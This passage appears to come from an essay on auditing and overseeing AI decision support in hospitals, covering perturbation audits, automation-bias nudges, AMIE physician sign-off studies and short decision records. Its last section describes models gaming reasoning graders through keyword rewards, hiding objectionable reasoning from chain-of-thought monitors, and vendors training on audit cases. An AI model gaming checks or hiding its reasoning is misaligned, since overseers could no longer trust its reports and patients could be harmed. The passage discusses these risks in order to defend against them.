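The cases should be recent ones from the hospital's own wards, with extra patients near a treatment threshold, where a misread number does harm. Only the last edit requires access to the raw reasoning chain and a way to restart the model from an altered chain. A hospital can do this with an open-weight model, but would need the vendor's help with most other models. Without that help, it can still run the first four edits, using the answers and whatever explanation the system displays.

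Two clinicians with no stake in the purchase should write down the acceptable answers before anyone runs the model, and discard any edit that they disagree about or that makes no medical sense. Clinicians reviewed Xu and colleagues' edits only after the experiment, and found that the original answer was nearly always still defensible, so an unchanged answer proved little. For edits about intensive care or consent, a patient representative should join the two clinicians, because the acceptable answers depend on values as well as medicine.

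The limit for decisive facts uses the same arithmetic as the safety team's sample of chains. If the system handles 299 different cases without a dangerous failure, the hospital can be 95% confident that it fails dangerously in less than 1% of cases like the ones tested. This rule is strict enough to stop some good systems, because a system that fails in only 0.2% of cases has a 45% chance of at least one failure in 299. To allow one failure at the same confidence, the hospital needs about 473 cases.

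Tests that vary an irrelevant fact also need large samples, because models sometimes change their answers at random. Suppose 100 pairs of cases differ only in the patient's age, and the model's answer changes in 50 of them, favouring the younger patient in 30 and the older in 20. A split at least this uneven would arise by chance about one time in five. With 400 pairs and the same proportions, the split would be 120 to 80, which would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

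If the two clinicians each need three minutes per case, judging 300 cases takes them 30 hours in total. Reading several thousand long chains would take far longer. The hospital would have to repeat the audit whenever the vendor changed the model, though it could reuse many of the clinicians' answers. The audit can find only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to test for.

### A warning light for clinicians

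Once the system is in use, clinicians can guard against its influence by committing to their own answer before they see the system's, although this takes some of the time the system was supposed to save. A quicker option is to tell them which answers to treat with suspicion.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, reports a trial of this idea. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. The treatment group also saw a general reminder of how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light, both based on the average rating from three AI models of different families. The control group saw only the recommendations.

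Physicians who got the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If all the gain came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points. This is some of the best evidence that a small change to the screen can help physicians deal with bad advice, though the interval includes very small effects.

The physicians received more than a "nudge", because a red light also gave them the new information that other models' outputs cast doubt on the answer. The trial tested the reminder and the light together, so it can't show whether the physicians thought harder or just followed the light. If they followed it, they may be just as willing to trust a green light when the dose is wrong.

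The light would also be less reliable on a ward, where errors are rarer than in the trial. Suppose it turns red for 80% of faulty recommendations and 10% of sound ones:

| Faulty recommendations | Red lights that are right |
|---|---|
| 50%, as in the trial | 89% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 1% | 7% |

At a 1% error rate, a doctor would see about twelve false red lights for every true one and would soon learn to ignore them. The light might also miss the enoxaparin error if the three models don't have the chart.

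### Sign-off before the patient sees anything

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a research system that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that questions patients by text chat but must not give them individual medical advice. A second AI agent screens each reply and rewrites it if it contains such advice. After the interview, AMIE writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. A physician later opens both next to the full transcript, in an interface called the clinician cockpit. She can edit them, and then either approves the message or arranges a follow-up. The patient receives no diagnosis or plan until she decides.

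This arrangement guarantees somebody a chance to stop an error, and the physician doesn't have to be present for the interview. In a test with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios, physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing AMIE's work than physicians in an earlier study had spent on a full text consultation. The reviewing physicians approved 56 of the 60 messages, some after editing.

However, independent physicians judged that the reviewers' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. When the same reviewers edited work by less experienced physicians, the diagnoses improved in 12 scenarios. An automated grader marked AMIE's leading diagnosis as right in 49 scenarios, so at least 7 of the 56 approved messages came from scenarios where that diagnosis was wrong.

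Vedadi and colleagues point out that the physicians had no training for this task and that many of their edits added safety advice, which the ratings may not have captured well. They also found that physicians consistently corrected details AMIE had invented. A physician with access to the patient and the hospital's usual tools might do better. But a hospital should not assume that a physician's signature means the physician has caught any wrong diagnoses, especially if the AI is often better at diagnosis than the physician.

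To shorten the notes, physicians often deleted AMIE's justification for its list of possible diagnoses. The next doctor, or a safety team auditing the case later, would then see the conclusions without the reasons. Keeping the original draft alongside the approved version would easily solve this.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) later tested AMIE with real patients under a different arrangement. AMIE interviewed 100 patients at a Boston clinic up to five days before their urgent care appointments. It told them about possible diagnoses during the chat, while a physician watched live and could step in. No supervisor had to stop a chat, but one corrected AMIE after it placed a patient's past surgery in the future. With no stops in 100 chats, the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as about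 3%, and having a physician watch every chat is too expensive for routine use.

The clinicians who then saw the patients were supposed to receive AMIE's transcript and summary beforehand, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they had not had a chance to review either. Because the appointment went ahead regardless, a busy clinician could skip the material. She could not do so if the message to the patient required her approval.

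The researchers also replaced AMIE's underlying model halfway through because it was responding too slowly. They expected only a minimal loss of performance. Replacing it was reasonable with a physician watching, but a hospital should repeat its perturbation audit after this kind of change.

Schaekermann and Chen (2026), in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, announced a larger US trial with the healthcare company Included Health, and Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* later described it as ongoing. Google still calls AMIE a research system that needs more study before real-world use. Included Health (2026) says it has also piloted a patient-facing assistant for routine questions, with clinical oversight and set procedures for handing patients over to a clinician.

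### A short decision record

Physicians who sign off on a recommendation need something shorter than the chain and more specific than "kidney function adequate". A decision record could list the facts the system used, the alternatives it rejected and the value judgments it made. For the woman with pneumonia, supposing that the 80 kg came from an old outpatient visit, it might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
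|---|---|
| Facts used | Age 82, female; creatinine 1.6 (today's blood test); weight 80 kg (outpatient visit, three years ago) |
| Recommendation | Clearance 34, threshold 30: enoxaparin 40 mg once daily |
| What would change it | A weight below 70 kg |
| Alternatives rejected | 30 mg once daily, because clearance is above 30 |
| Value judgments | If she deteriorates, comfort comes before survival; patient not asked |

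The record exposes both of the original faults. The date beside the weight is a reason to doubt it, and a program can compare it with the current chart before anyone reads the record. The line about what would change the dose comes from setting the clearance to 30 and solving for the weight:

weight = 30 × 72 × 1.6 / (58 × 0.85) ≈ 70 kg

It identifies the fact the pharmacist should check if she has time for only one. The last line separates the assumption about comfort from the medical facts and shows that nobody asked the patient. Readers often overlook a missing step but are more likely to notice the words "patient not asked", and a doctor can then go to the bedside and ask.

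Checking the record would miss other faults. If a nurse had typed 80 kg into today's chart by mistake, the record would match the chart, though someone who saw the patient might question the weight. If the model gave 30 mg to every woman over 80, it could still fill in the kidney figures, and the record would look correct even though those figures hadn't affected the dose. A bias against treating old people could appear under "facts used" as "frail, poor prognosis", with nothing under "value judgments". The list of rejected alternatives would also omit any that the model never considered.

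Hospitals can close some of these gaps by having software, rather than the model, fill in part of the record. The software can copy the weight and creatinine, with their dates, directly from the chart and recalculate the dose. It can also put the same questions on every form, such as whether anyone asked the patient and which other treatments were available, so that the model can't omit a topic unnoticed. The reasons and value judgments would still come from the model, and a perturbation audit is a better way to test those.

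No trial has tested a record like this one. The nearest evidence comes from a checklist that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave to people checking a web agent's work. People recognised more wrong answers with the checklist than with a flowchart, but they also took longer. The enoxaparin record has fewer than 100 words, so a clinician could read it in under half a minute and would spend most of the time checking its contents.

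### Delay, routine clicks and reasons written to please

Every gate delays care for some patients whose recommendation was right. As an invented example, suppose a hospital handles 500 AI-assisted drug orders a day and a pharmacist spends two minutes on each. The reviews take nearly 17 hours, and some patients will get their medicine late. If a program first compares every order with the chart and passes on only the 5% with a mismatch or a value near a threshold, the pharmacist can review those 25 orders in 50 minutes. Advice about intensive care can usually wait for a conversation with the patient, so a mandatory gate does little harm there. In an emergency there may be no time for any gate, and the hospital must either rely on its release test or not use the system.

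Reviewers at these gates can also start approving recommendations out of habit. A high approval rate doesn't prove that this has happened, because good drafts deserve approval. A hospital can find out by planting faulty recommendations in the review queue and counting how many the reviewers catch, with software that stops the planted errors from reaching a patient. Planted errors can also give reviewers a reason to keep checking. In Lijo's model, people sensibly stop checking once errors become rare enough, and one planted error in every 50 orders would keep errors common enough to make checking worthwhile, provided that reviewers are held accountable for the ones they miss. The design of the review form can also encourage checking. A pharmacist can tick a box marked "weight checked" without looking, but she has to find the weight in the chart if the form requires her to type it.

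The worry that models will learn to write whatever satisfies a checker is harder to answer, because two of the sources here give grounds for it. In ReFIne, a model earned the full reward for referring to its earlier sections if the words "understanding", "facts" and "plan" appeared anywhere in its working. Sun and colleagues checked for abuse by asking Claude Opus whether each reference used the section it mentioned, and it judged that 92% to 98% did. That is reassuring about the text, but a reference can fit its context and still have no influence on the answer.

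*Critique of impure reason* suggests including AI graders of reasoning in the training reward. It also recommends monitoring reasoning chains for unsafe reasoning. These aims conflict because a model rewarded for its reasoning, like one trained to satisfy auditors, may drop the objectionable sentence and keep giving the same advice, which monitoring could then miss.

Developers can reduce this risk by keeping audit graders and cases out of training. A perturbation audit is also harder to game than a grader of prose, because most of its tests measure how changes to the patient's data affect the recommendation. A vendor that obtained the test cases could still train a model to pass them, so the hospital should keep its cases private and replace them regularly.
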